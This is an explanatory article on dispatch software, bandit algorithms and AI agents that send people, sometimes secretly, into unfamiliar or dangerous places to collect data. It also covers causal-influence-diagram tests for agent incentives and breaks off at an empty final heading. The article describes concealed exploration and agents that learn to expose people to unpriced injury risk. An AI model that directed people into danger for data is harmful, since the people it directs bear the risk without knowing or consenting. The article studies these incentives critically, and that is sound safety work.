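# AI systems that send people into risk to gather data

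## What it means for a system to learn from the people it directs

Many computer systems now decide where people go. Navigation apps pick routes for drivers, delivery platforms assign couriers to addresses, planning software sends rangers to particular parts of a park, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) have begun to hire people for errands. Most of these systems also record what happens on each trip and use those records to choose later trips. Each trip therefore produces data as well as a delivery or patrol. If the system's objective gives the data any weight, the system can score better by sending someone to a slower or more dangerous place just because it has few records from there. The *directed person*, whose route, task or location the system chooses or recommends, takes the risk, while most of the benefit goes to people who travel later and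 to whoever runs the system.

### Two roads

Suppose dispatch software sends drivers one at a time from a depot to the same town. The known road takes 30 minutes. A new road takes either 20 minutes, with probability 0.4, or 40 minutes, with probability 0.6, for an average of 32. One trip shows which time is correct. That first trip also carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury because the hazards are unmarked. Someone marks them afterwards, which removes the extra risk.

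For the next trip alone the known road wins, 30 minutes against 32. Choosing it is *exploitation*: taking the option that looks best on present knowledge. Sending the driver down the new road is *exploration*: choosing an option partly for what it will teach the system. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a potentially worse decision now for the sake of better ones later, and the two roads show how much better. If the new road turns out fast, every later driver takes it. If it turns out slow, they all go back to the old one. A later trip then takes, on average,

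0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26 minutes

instead of 30. Those 4 minutes per later trip are the *value of information*, the expected improvement in later decisions from an observation, before anyone subtracts its cost. The definition comes from decision analysis. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems*, a 2024 paper on that method, puts it as the rise in expected utility from having the information at the moment of choosing, and obtains a net value by taking off what the information cost. The gross value is never negative, since further information always reduces, or at worst leaves unchanged, the expected loss from the best decision; *Value of Information* (2017) relies on this to set an upper bound on what any new data could be worth. So the cost side has to do all the restraining.

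Here one trip takes 2 extra minutes, and each later trip saves 4. After N later trips the net gain is 4N − 2 minutes, which is positive from the first later trip and reaches 398 minutes after a hundred.

The dispatcher's objective ignores injury to the person it directs unless it includes a *harm term*, a part that counts such injury. Clinical trials have an equivalent. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives a rule that sampling should stop once the expected value of the next group's data falls below the cost per patient. This rule protects patients only to the extent that the cost includes harm to them.

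*Regret*, the usual measure for learning systems, is the total shortfall against always choosing the best option. It similarly leaves out who bears the losses. A dispatcher that never tries the new road loses 4 minutes a trip on average, or 404 over 101 trips. One that tries it once loses 6 minutes on average on that trip and nothing afterwards. By this measure, exploring is again better by 398 minutes, but the first driver bears the whole 6-minute loss and all of the injury risk, while the next hundred drivers get the savings.

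Some systems score a trip by *information gain* instead, the expected reduction in the system's uncertainty, whether or not any decision improves. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, give the standard definition. Uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log p, and the worth of an experiment, following the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the expected fall in entropy from before the result to after it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For the new road,

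−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits

and the first trip removes all of it.

Suppose instead that the new road takes either 31 or 40 minutes, with the same probabilities as before. The trip still yields 0.97 bits, but its value of information is zero, because the known road is faster in both cases and every later driver will take it. A dispatcher that maximises bits could put a driver at risk to gather information that nobody will use.

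*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing what to learn by information gain can be arbitrarily poor. Suppose two unknown facts take the same resources to learn. One is a fair coin flip, so learning it gains one bit. The other is true with probability q, below one half, so learning it gains less than one bit. If a wrong guess about the coin flip causes a loss of ε and a wrong guess about the other fact causes a loss of 1, learning the coin flip is worth ε/(2q) times as much as learning the other fact. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, that ratio is one hundredth, and a smaller ε makes it as small as one likes. Choosing by information gain would still select the coin flip every time.

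A designer might avoid value of information because it can be hard to calculate, a problem Manathunga and colleagues describe in disease surveillance. Maximising expected utility requires putting the worth of a result and the cost of sampling into the same units, such as dollars, but health agencies often cannot say in advance how a result will improve anyone's health. Targets for statistical precision avoid this problem. In a system that dispatches people, such targets would also let the designer avoid deciding what value to put on an injury.

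The last definition concerns the reason for an assignment and doesn't require a theory of software's desires. An assignment has a *data-collection motive* if it would have been different had the system been unable to keep or use the resulting data. With its memory off, the dispatcher compares averages of 30 minutes for the known road and 32 for the new one, and picks the known road. With its memory on, it assigns the new road, so that assignment has the motive. If the two probabilities were reversed, the new road would average 28 minutes and the dispatcher would choose it with its memory on or off. The assignment would then have no data-collection motive, even though the system would learn just as much and the driver would run the same extra risk. It might still be a bad assignment.

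### Three conditions

The problem arises only when the system chooses the assignment and receives the data, and a person bears the risk. For example, a dispatch system might send a driver down a new road to learn how long the trip takes. If she instead tries the road out of curiosity, she chose the risk herself. If her travel time never reaches the system, sending her was merely bad advice. If a drone scouts the road, no person is at risk.

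Part of this is called "delegated sensing" in neuroscience and robotics, a term Tummala and Hartmann (2026) use in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* for arrangements in which one agent chooses how to sense and another carries it out. Their example is a person steering a remote robot. With the two roads, the roles are reversed, because the software decides what to observe and a person goes and has the experience.

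How far the system "chooses" for people is a matter of degree. A driver can usually ignore an app, but a recommendation comes close to an instruction when someone doesn't know the alternatives or would find it too much effort to work out which is best. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019), a study of recommendation systems that must explore, gives these as two reasons why people may follow recommendations.

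The published model closest to the two roads is in Li and Duan's *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025). It has one safe road with a fixed, known condition and any number of risky roads that switch at random between a good state and a bad one. Drivers who meet a hazard on a risky road, such as black ice, poor visibility or a jam, report it to the platform, which updates its estimate of the probability that the road is in its bad state. Li and Duan compared drivers who minimise their own travel time with the plan that minimises everyone's travel time over the long run. They found that selfish drivers use a risky road too much when this probability is low, which clogs it, and too little when the probability is high. In a two-road simulation, the switch came at 45 percent. Above that, the optimal plan would in some cases send drivers onto the risky road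 when they would otherwise have stayed off it.

The incentive to explore can be very strong. Li and Duan proved that, as future trips count for more, selfish routing can lead to total travel times arbitrarily many times the optimum. With a driver in every period and each period weighted at 99 percent of the one before, the worst case is at least 100 times the optimum. That case is contrived, with road conditions chosen to make it as bad as possible. A more important limitation is that the model counts only travel time, so it treats black ice as a delay and ignores the danger to the driver.

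### Four ways a system comes by the data

In the mildest case, the dispatcher collects data as a by-product. It always sends drivers down the road that looks best for them and logs how long they took. It can learn a lot this way. Raghavan and colleagues proved, for a standard class of learning problems, that if users' circumstances vary enough, a system that always takes the best-looking option does almost as well as any other system. A driver who starts close to the new road might find it faster on average and take it in her own interest, and the dispatcher would then learn whether it is faster for everyone else.

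*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes how Tesla takes data from cars it has sold, trains new models on it and sends updates to every vehicle. Although the owners decide where to drive, Raji and Dobbe treat the practice as risky exploration. They argue that the Autopilot driver-assistance feature was in effect in public beta-testing when a Tesla using it crashed fatally in Florida in May 2016. If the data influenced any decision in that case, it was more likely the decision to release the feature than an owner's choice of route.

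The dispatcher can also tell the driver that the purpose of the trip is to collect data, and she can accept it on those terms. Uber hired test drivers to log thousands of miles for its self-driving programme, and in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The driver knew the purpose of the trip, but that did not protect the woman. According to Raji and Dobbe, US accident investigators found that Uber's managers could check on their operators' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so".

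A third possibility is that programmers write exploration into the algorithm and the company does not mention it. The dispatcher might send one driver in fifty down a little-used road and present the route like any other. This is *concealed exploration*, which the directed person cannot tell apart from advice given for her own benefit. It is unclear how common this is in navigation, and the theorists contradict each other. Bahar and colleagues write that navigation systems offer the best known route most of the time and "explore occasionally". Li and Duan write that Waze and Google Maps widely use the purely short-sighted policy, which never explores on purpose. Both remarks introduce mathematical models, so neither settles what the apps do. The evidence from online work is firmer. In *The Experimental Hand*, Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran followed one of the world's largest digital labour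 platforms over time and found that it experimented on its workers in three regimes, which they call explicit, concealed and unbounded. They studied the workers' autonomy rather than physical danger.

Finally, an agent may have learned to seek information without anyone programming it to. Suppose that developers train a dispatcher to minimise total driving time over a month. Trying the new road early saves 4N − 2 minutes, so training will tend to favour versions of the dispatcher that try it, even though none of its code is written for exploration. An engineer could read the whole program and sincerely but wrongly report that the dispatcher does not explore. Tummala and Hartmann distinguish epistemic goals, which aim at knowledge, from instrumental goals, which aim at some outcome. Sensing that reduces uncertainty can serve either. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble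 Influence Diagrams* (2022) is part of a formal theory of when a decision-maker has an incentive to observe something.

### Where the question came from

The standard mathematical model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, which describes a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and must find out which pays best by playing them. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces the model's original motivation to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to produce useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible. Web companies later used bandit algorithms to choose news articles and search results, where a failed experiment does little more than show someone a dull headline.

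Researchers raised concerns about this use in 2016. The *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016), held in San Francisco in February, argued that even tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans, because they vary what users experience. It counted automated explore-exploit algorithms among these tests. Four days earlier, Kate Crawford, Sarah Bird and Hanna Wallach had started a project at Microsoft on what they called autonomous experimentation. The project page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), said there had been very little public or scientific debate about how such experiments affect people.

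The three then wrote *Exploring or Exploiting?* with Solon Barocas and Fernando Diaz, and later work on the subject usually cites it. The paper called the matter urgent because it affected infrastructure that large populations depend on, including transport and healthcare. In slides for a talk that November, Bird and colleagues asked for three things familiar from medical research ethics: respect for users' autonomy, as little risk to them as possible, and a fair distribution of the remaining risk.

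In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems. To learn about its environment, an agent sometimes has to take actions that do not look ideal and whose effects it does not yet understand. Their examples mostly involved harm to the machine or its surroundings: a robot helicopter that flies into the ground, a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, a power grid under faulty control. They thought that systems which only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". That is reasonable for speech systems, but not for the two-road dispatcher, which also only outputs a recommendation yet puts a driver on an unmarked road.

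"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and that it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer. An AI dispatcher may also have a safer way to learn, such as a survey, a drone or a call to the highway authority. The case for sending a driver is only as strong as what she would add to the information from those sources.

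Their simplest remedy is harder to apply here. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and Amodei and colleagues said that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Nobody has yet listed the hazards on the new road, and the first trip is partly meant to find them. Raji and Dobbe later connected the two lines of work by discussing safe exploration with pedestrians and drivers as the ones in danger. They cited Bird and colleagues for the point that justifying such a risk is itself an ethical dilemma.

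## How learning algorithms come to prefer unfamiliar and risky assignments

A dispatcher that always takes the option with the best average so far can get stuck on a poor one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated this with three options that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. The program assumed 50 percent for anything it had not tried. If it started with the weakest option and had two successes, it kept choosing that option, because 70 percent was still better than the 50 percent it assumed for the others. Designers add exploration to prevent this, and the standard methods differ a good deal in how strongly they favour places with little data.

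### Three rules for choosing

Suppose 600 of 1,000 trips to district A went well (the parcel arrived on time, say), compared with 400 of 1,000 to district B and 2 of 5 to district C. B and C have the same success rate, 40 percent, but C has far less data. The table gives the chance that the next driver goes to each district. The trip counts and the Thompson sampling figures come from an example by Russo and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the definitions of the rules.

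| How the dispatcher chooses | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Epsilon-greedy* choice is the crudest method. With probability 1 − ε the dispatcher picks the district with the best average, and with probability ε it picks any district at random. The random draw is as likely to send a driver to B, which a thousand trips have all but ruled out as the best district, as to C, so half of the drivers who go somewhere other than A make trips that serve no purpose. *Exploration and Persuasion* gives a schedule in which ε shrinks as t^(−1/3), where t counts the trips so far. After 10,010 trips, the dispatcher still chooses at random for about one trip in 22. The rule would be absurd for choosing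 whole routes, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of road segments, and most of them are detours that nobody would drive.

Over time, epsilon-greedy choice can even come to avoid uncertain options. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, compared options with the same average payoff, one of them perfectly steady and the others variable. They proved that, under fairly broad conditions and with ε shrinking over time, the probability of choosing the steady one approaches 1. When a variable option starts badly, the program mostly stops choosing it and collects little of the data that would correct the low average. When it starts well, the program keeps choosing it and the average soon comes down. "Risk" in their title means variability in the recorded payoffs, which may have nothing to do with injury.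 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every system that explores favours the unknown. One of their remedies is an *exploration bonus*, an amount added to an option's score because the system has little data on it.

The *upper confidence bound* method uses such a bonus for every choice. The dispatcher scores each district as

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of trips so far to all districts and n is the number to this one. The driver goes to the district with the highest score, which is roughly the best average that the district could have, given its record. *Exploration and Persuasion* derives the same bonus with the planned total number of trips, T, in place of t. The true average then lies within that distance of the recorded one with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴.

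Suppose that a firm has made 10,010 trips, 10,000 of them to a busy district and 10 to a quiet one, and that every trip earns a reward between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of 10,010 is about 9.21, so the bonuses are

quiet district: √(2 × 9.21 / 10) ≈ 1.36

busy district: √(2 × 9.21 / 10,000) ≈ 0.04

If the busy district has a perfect record and every trip to the quiet one has failed, the busy district scores 1.04 and the quiet one scores 1.36, so the quiet one still gets the next driver. The dispatcher would send seven drivers there, all for a reward of zero, before returning to the busy district. About 250 trips later, the logarithm would have grown enough for it to send another driver to the quiet district. With less extreme averages, 0.9 for the busy district and 0.5 for the quiet one, it would send 84 drivers in a row to the quiet district if those averages held.

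The bonus depends only on t and n, so a district where the firm opened last week gets the same bonus as one where drivers won't stop after dark, if n is the same for both.

Engineers can shrink the bonus, and they often should. In a simulated recommendation problem with 1,000 items, Russo and colleagues got the least regret from a bonus at 5 percent of its standard size. At that size, the quiet district above would get the next driver only if its average came within about 0.07 of the busy district's. Under the textbook formula, the quiet district gets the next driver whatever its record, but a company's bonus could be much smaller.

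*Thompson sampling*, devised in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses partly at random. For each district, the dispatcher randomly draws one success rate from those the records leave plausible, with likelier rates drawn more often. It then sends the driver to the district with the highest draw. Five trips leave a wide range of plausible rates for C, so its draw beats A's 18 percent of the time. Given the records, that is also the probability that C is the best district. B's 40 percent success rate is based on a thousand trips, so its draw almost never wins.

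In the previous section's two-road example, the new road has a 40 percent chance of being faster, so Thompson sampling sends the first driver down it with the same probability. If it sends her down the known road instead, the next driver has the same 40 percent chance of getting the new road. The chance that at least one of the first five drivers gets the new road is 92 percent.

These odds don't depend on how many trips remain. If the firm were closing tomorrow, the last driver would still have a 40 percent chance of getting the new road, although nobody would ever use what she learned. Russo and colleagues make the same point with a gambler playing slot machines until his friends arrive. If he has fewer plays left than there are arms to pull, he does better to stick with the best of the arms he tries at the start.

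They also describe a problem in which one action never gives the highest reward but reveals which other action does. Thompson sampling never takes the revealing action, because it only picks actions that might be the best. Phoning the highway authority is a similar action because it delivers no parcels. A dispatcher that used Thompson sampling to choose between the call and the roads would never call, and would send drivers to find out which road is best.

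### What the first trip is worth

None of these rules works out what a trip would be worth to later drivers. The formula for that is the *expected value of sample information*:

EVSI = E_y [ max_a E(U | a, y) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an option, y is a possible result of the trip and U is utility. The first part is the utility of the best option after each possible result, averaged over the results. The second part is the utility of the best option without the trip.

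For the two roads, if utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the first part is −26 and the second is −30. The EVSI is therefore 4 minutes per later trip, as in the previous section. The first trip adds 2 minutes on average, so one later trip is enough to make up for it.

That assumes one trip shows whether the new road is fast, but a traffic jam could make a fast road look slow. Suppose the first trip gives the wrong impression one time in five, whether the road is fast or slow. The new road then looks fast with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Later drivers who take it on that evidence average about 25.5 minutes, because it may still be slow. If it looks slow, they stay on the known road, which takes 30 minutes. Later drivers therefore average 28 minutes overall. If the dispatcher learns nothing more from later trips, the first trip saves each later driver an average of 2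 minutes instead of 4, and it takes two later drivers to more than make up for the first driver's expected delay.

A dispatcher that used this formula would avoid some pointless trips. For example, it would not send a driver down the new road on the firm's last trip before closing. But more careful reasoning about information can also put more people on the unfamiliar road. In the original case, if even one more trip were to follow, this dispatcher would always send the first driver there, whereas Thompson sampling does so 40 percent of the time.

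### How the danger drops out

The new road's extra 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury did not affect any of these figures. Utility depended only on travel time, so a risk of 1 in 10 would have produced the same figures.

Counting injuries as bad trips would change little, because injuries are so rare. Suppose an injury scores 0 and a good trip scores 1. A risk of 1 in 10,000 then lowers a district's average by at most 0.0001. Even the small bonus for the busy district is over 400 times as large. A short record would not reveal the danger either. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip, there is a 99 percent chance that ten trips pass without an injury. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without an injury, and by then the district is no longer unfamiliar.

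A much larger penalty, such as −1,000 for an injury, would push rewards outside the range of 0 to 1, and the guarantee behind the confidence bound would then need a bonus about a thousand times as large. That bonus would outweigh ordinary differences between districts, so the dispatcher would spread drivers across the least-known places. An upper confidence bound is also optimistic by design, so it scores a district with ten trips and no injuries as if it had the best safety record consistent with those trips. A separate limit on harm avoids both problems.

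Records can also make dangerous places look better than they are, because when a driver crashes, the log may show only a very late arrival or none at all. Suppose 1,000 drivers take a road, 990 of them arrive after 25 minutes and 10 crash. If the software drops unfinished trips, the road's average is 25 minutes. If someone later closes each crashed trip at 120 minutes, the average is still only 25.95. In both cases the road appears faster than a safe one that takes 27 minutes, even though one trip in a hundred ends in a crash.

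Dropped records also distort the confidence bound. When n counts only trips with a recorded result, a district at ten trips stays at ten and keeps its bonus of 1.36 if no later driver reports back, so the algorithm keeps sending drivers there. The dispatcher's staff would soon notice a case that extreme, but they might easily miss a district where one result in ten disappears.

Published systems handle data in ways that could leave injuries out. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested a dispatch program at the ride-hailing company DiDi and removed records with partial or missing information before computing the results. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) describe a program at the food-delivery company DoorDash that learns from a reward that needs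 a drop-off time, so the formula gives no value for an order that never arrives. They monitored cancellations separately during their live experiment. Both are ordinary ways to handle data, and neither paper suggests that any missing record involved an injury.

### Why a place has little data

Some places have few records because people who know they are dangerous stay away. An exploration bonus can therefore send people toward hazards. In Li and Duan's model of risky roads, drivers who think only of their own trip stop using a road when it is likely to be hazardous, so reports from it stop too.

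But a district may lack data for many harmless reasons. Its road may have opened last month, or few customers may live there. The algorithm may also have caused the gap by dropping the district after a few unlucky trips, as Haupt and Narayanan's result would predict. And many dangerous places have ample data, such as a busy junction with a long accident history.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 districts are hazardous and that drivers avoid 80 of them. Another 180 districts are safe but get few trips for other reasons. Of the 260 districts with little data, 80, or 31 percent, are then hazardous. A dispatcher that favours these 260 districts sends people into danger about three times as often as one that picks from all 1,000 at random, although most of the places it picks are safe. The numbers are invented, and the real ratio would depend on how much drivers know and how free they are to act on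 it. Someone who knows the area could often explain why a district has so few trips, but no one could work out the reason from the trip count alone.

Drivers' refusals can affect the algorithm indirectly. DiDi's program multiplies the value of each possible match by the predicted probability that the trip will go ahead. If drivers turn down orders in a district they fear, that probability should fall, and the program should offer fewer orders there. This protects drivers only as long as they can refuse, and it would also cut service to a safe district with a bad reputation.

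### What companies have published

The published accounts from Lyft, DiDi and DoorDash describe a great deal of learning but much less exploration. None describes sending a driver or courier to an unfamiliar place to collect data about it.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a matching algorithm that Lyft introduced in 2021. The algorithm estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn, and matches drivers with riders to raise long-term earnings. It updates these estimates from requests, fares and matches as they come in. It always acts on its current estimates, and the paper describes no bonus for trying unfamiliar matches and no random choice, so the algorithm gathers data as a by-product of matching.

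Azagirre and colleagues ran into the problem of unfamiliar places. If no trips involve a location, the program never updates its estimate of that location's value, and the estimate may be poor. They addressed this by using information from nearby areas, with more weight on the closest, which puts nobody at risk. This method may work well for estimating earnings, but it would be less reliable for hazards, since one street can be much more dangerous than the next.

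DiDi's researchers built an upper confidence bound into their program to choose among 41 cut-off levels, between 0 and 0.3, for the probability that a trip would go ahead. The program discarded possible matches below the cut-off. The cut-off applied to all matches in a city, so exploring different levels did not favor any particular street. This method did not reach large-scale use because the company's infrastructure had no simple way to feed back the overall results in time. When Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tuned the rest of the program on simulations of two cities, the best settings relied more on the immediate fare early in the day, when estimates of each location's value were still based on little data, and more on those estimates later, whereas an exploration bonus would have had the opposite effect.

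DoorDash provides the clearest case of deliberate exploration. Its program adjusts the weight the dispatcher gives to fast delivery relative to batching, which means giving one courier several orders at once. The program chooses among five settings, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual weight on speed. To gather data, Wu and colleagues had it make every choice at random for about two days, in 0.5 percent of the company's regions at a time. They trained a first version on the results, then collected two more days of data with half of the choices random. The two rounds produced about 3.46 million data points.

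Some couriers must have received different orders because of those random settings, so their assignments had a data-collection motive under the previous section's definition. There is no sign that the work was more dangerous, and the couriers were still carrying ordinary orders for the same stores.

DoorDash trained the version it put into service to favor familiar choices rather than explore. Wu and colleagues added a training penalty that lowers the estimated value of choices with little data behind them, since such estimates can be too high by chance. In a two-week test across about 4,000 regions, the program raised the share of batched orders by about half a percentage point and cut couriers' active time by about 1.3 seconds per delivery, with no significant change in delivery times.

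These companies' stated objectives are similar. DoorDash's reward falls as delivery time rises and as the courier takes longer than a direct trip would. DiDi tracked total driver income and the shares of requests that drivers accepted and completed. Lyft's algorithm maximises driver earnings. *GenMatch* (2026), on another ride-hailing dispatcher, lists acceptance, completion, pickup time and the money value of rides. None of these measures counts injuries. The companies may handle safety elsewhere, and Azagirre and colleagues mention that Lyft has other algorithms for the safety of riders and drivers. But a matching program can account for those algorithms only if their output affects which matches it may make or how it scores them.

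The published evidence on navigation is mostly theory and simulation. Cohen and Mansour write in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2019) that a driving app "needs periodically to send drivers on exploratory routes" to observe the delays there. They make this remark to introduce a mathematical model and do not report that any app does so.

Åkerblom, Chen and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Online Learning of Energy Consumption for Navigation of Electric Vehicles*, come closer to a working system. They used Thompson sampling and a version of the upper confidence bound to find routes that use little battery power, with simulated traffic from Luxembourg, Monaco and Turin. Their program first uses physics to estimate the energy each road should take, based on its length, slope and speed, which steers exploration towards reasonable routes. They chose energy partly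 because mobile phones already provide plenty of data on travel times, while energy use depends on the type of vehicle and has to be measured by sensors inside it. They argue that exploration is most useful when few vehicles can collect the data. By that reasoning, a navigation app has less to gain from experimenting on busy roads than on roads where few of its users drive.

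## AI agents that seek information without being programmed to, and hire people to get it

An agent trained only to earn reward can learn to gather information even if its code has no exploration bonus or random draw. This can happen under *partial observation*, when the agent can't see everything that matters to its next decision.

Suppose an agent has to get a van across a river with two bridges. A flood has closed one of them, but the agent doesn't know which, and each bridge is equally likely to be the closed one. The agent gets 10 points for sending the van to the open bridge and none for sending it to the closed one. Before choosing, it can have someone walk to the north bridge and photograph it, which takes 1 point off its score.

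The agent earns 5 points on average if it guesses, and 10 − 1 = 9 if it asks for the photograph and acts on it. The photograph adds no points by itself and is useful only because it can change where the van goes next.

Asking for the photograph and using it scores 4 points more than guessing, so training tends to reinforce asking. The calculation accounts for the person who walks to the flooded river only through a 1-point deduction. If the walk carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury, guessing would become the better policy only with an added penalty of more than 4,000 points per serious injury, equal to the reward for 400 successful crossings.

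The agent may never learn any of this. Early in training it might ask for the photograph and then ignore it, which scores 5 − 1 = 4 points, less than the 5 it gets by guessing. Asking scores higher than guessing only once the agent picks the right bridge more than 60 percent of the time after seeing the photograph, because 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5. An agent that stops asking before it has learned to read photographs can end up guessing permanently.

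Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, trace the basic loop of language-model agents partly to ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions and their results so that the model can gather information and revise its plan. Programmers write the loop, but the model decides which facts to check and whether to send a person to check them.

### Drawing the incentive

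*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such incentives before training the agent. The method represents the agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, in which each node is a decision, a reward, or some other feature of the world. An arrow between two nodes means that the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the first node's value when it decides.

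For the dispatcher with two roads, the main chain is

assignment → returned data → later decision → reward

The assignment is the first driver's road, and the later decision is the road for everyone after her. The assignment also has a direct arrow to the reward, because the reward is higher when total travel time is lower, and that total includes the first trip. The new road's true speed, which the dispatcher can't observe, has arrows to the returned data and the reward. The dispatcher has a record of which road it assigned.

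The test for value of information applies to any fact X that the decision does not itself affect. First draw an arrow from X to the decision D, so that the agent observes X. Then X is useless to the agent, whatever numbers go with the diagram, if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here U_D stands for the rewards that the decision can affect, and Pa_D for everything the agent observes when it decides. The symbol ⊥ means that every path between X and those rewards is blocked, given the facts to the right of the bar. A known fact blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or is a common cause of the facts on either side. A common effect blocks a path when neither it nor anything it leads to is known. If any path is open, there are numbers for which observing X would raise the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues proved the test in both directions, so improving it would require knowing more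 than the arrows.

The returned data passes this test at the later decision. The road's speed affects both the data and the later travel times, and the dispatcher does not observe the speed directly, so the path from data to speed to reward is open. If the highway authority had already told the dispatcher the road's speed, that path would be blocked and the driver's data would have no value.

The other test concerns things the agent can influence. An optimal agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if its effect on X, taken apart from all its other effects, would change its expected reward. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

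E[U_{X_d} | Pa_D] ≠ E[U | Pa_D]

where U_{X_d} is the reward if X took the value it would have had under decision d and everything else stayed as it was. The diagram permits this exactly when the arrows lead from the decision to X and then from X to a reward.

The main chain runs from the assignment through the returned data to the reward, so the dispatcher can have an incentive to control what data comes back. Everitt and colleagues consider only one decision at a time, so applying their test to the assignment requires treating the later decision as a fixed rule, such as "take whichever road the data shows to be faster".

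Removing the arrow from the returned data to the later decision removes the incentive to collect the data, because the data can no longer lead to reward. In practice, the software that chooses later routes would have no access to the record of the first trip. The definition of a data-collection motive uses the same change.

The drawback of this change is that later drivers lose whatever the first trip could have taught. A developer could instead leave later trips out of the reward that trains the first assignment, and let other software use the data. Choosing the first assignment for its data would then earn no extra reward, and any learning would be a by-product. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a program that recommends posts. If the program earns reward for actual clicks, it can gain by changing users' opinions so that they click more. If it earns reward for the clicks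 that a separately trained model predicts, changing opinions gains it nothing, provided that the model predicts what the user would have clicked before seeing the recommendations.

An arrow runs from the assignment to the driver's injury, but without a harm term, no arrow runs from injury to the reward. The dispatcher therefore has no incentive to cause or prevent injury. Every optimal assignment could still hurt someone, because the definition of an incentive to control leaves out side effects, as Everitt and colleagues point out. But if an injured driver can't report, an arrow also runs from injury to the returned data, and the dispatcher can gain by keeping her safe until the report arrives.

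### Several decisions

Real dispatchers and agents make long series of decisions. Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt extended the value-of-information test to such series in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. Their procedure deletes any arrow that can't carry useful information into a decision, then checks the rest again, since deleting one arrow can make another useless. An arrow remains at the end exactly when observing its fact can be worth something for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

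They applied this to an AI that receives suggested actions from a person. The suggestions can have value of information because they help the AI learn what earns reward. In that case the incentive to seek information looks desirable.

The result holds if the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) covers cases that don't meet it, where relevant information from an earlier step is missing at a later one. A language-model agent that loses part of its record between steps could be such a case. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt left the study of control incentives over several decisions to future work.

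### From an incentive to behaviour

A trained system may not act on an incentive that appears in a diagram. Passing either test means only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive. For example, in the earlier case where the new road is always slower, the arrows are the same but the data is useless. The tests also assume an optimal agent, but the agent at the river might never learn to use photographs. Finally, the tests depend on the diagram showing the causes correctly.

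A missing path is more conclusive, because it means no optimal agent has that incentive, whatever the numbers are. A real system might still keep asking for data if earlier training had rewarded it for asking.

Everitt and colleagues also note that their method can't compare the strength of two incentives. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) partly address this limitation in *What You Earn from What You Learn*. They divide the best expected reward with some extra information by the best expected reward without it, and look for the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. In their example, a buyer can't tell a good used car from a bad one, and a perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.

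The same limit applies at the river. Without a photograph, the agent can still choose the bridge with the higher expected reward, which is at least half of what it would expect to earn with a photograph. In the example, a free photograph doubles the expected reward from 5 points to 10, which is the largest increase possible with two bridges. With ten bridges and only one open, perfect information could multiply the reward by ten. An agent that can't tell which of many situations it is in may therefore have much more to gain from sending someone to look.

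Berker and colleagues proved that deciding whether the ratio reaches a given size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The calculation becomes manageable when the agent can confuse only a few situations at a time. They also study the *value of recall*, the most an agent could gain from remembering observations it would otherwise forget. This gives an upper limit on how much a dispatcher could lose if its memory were switched off, but it is even harder to compute. Neither ratio subtracts the money spent or the injuries suffered to get the information.

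### Agents that hire people

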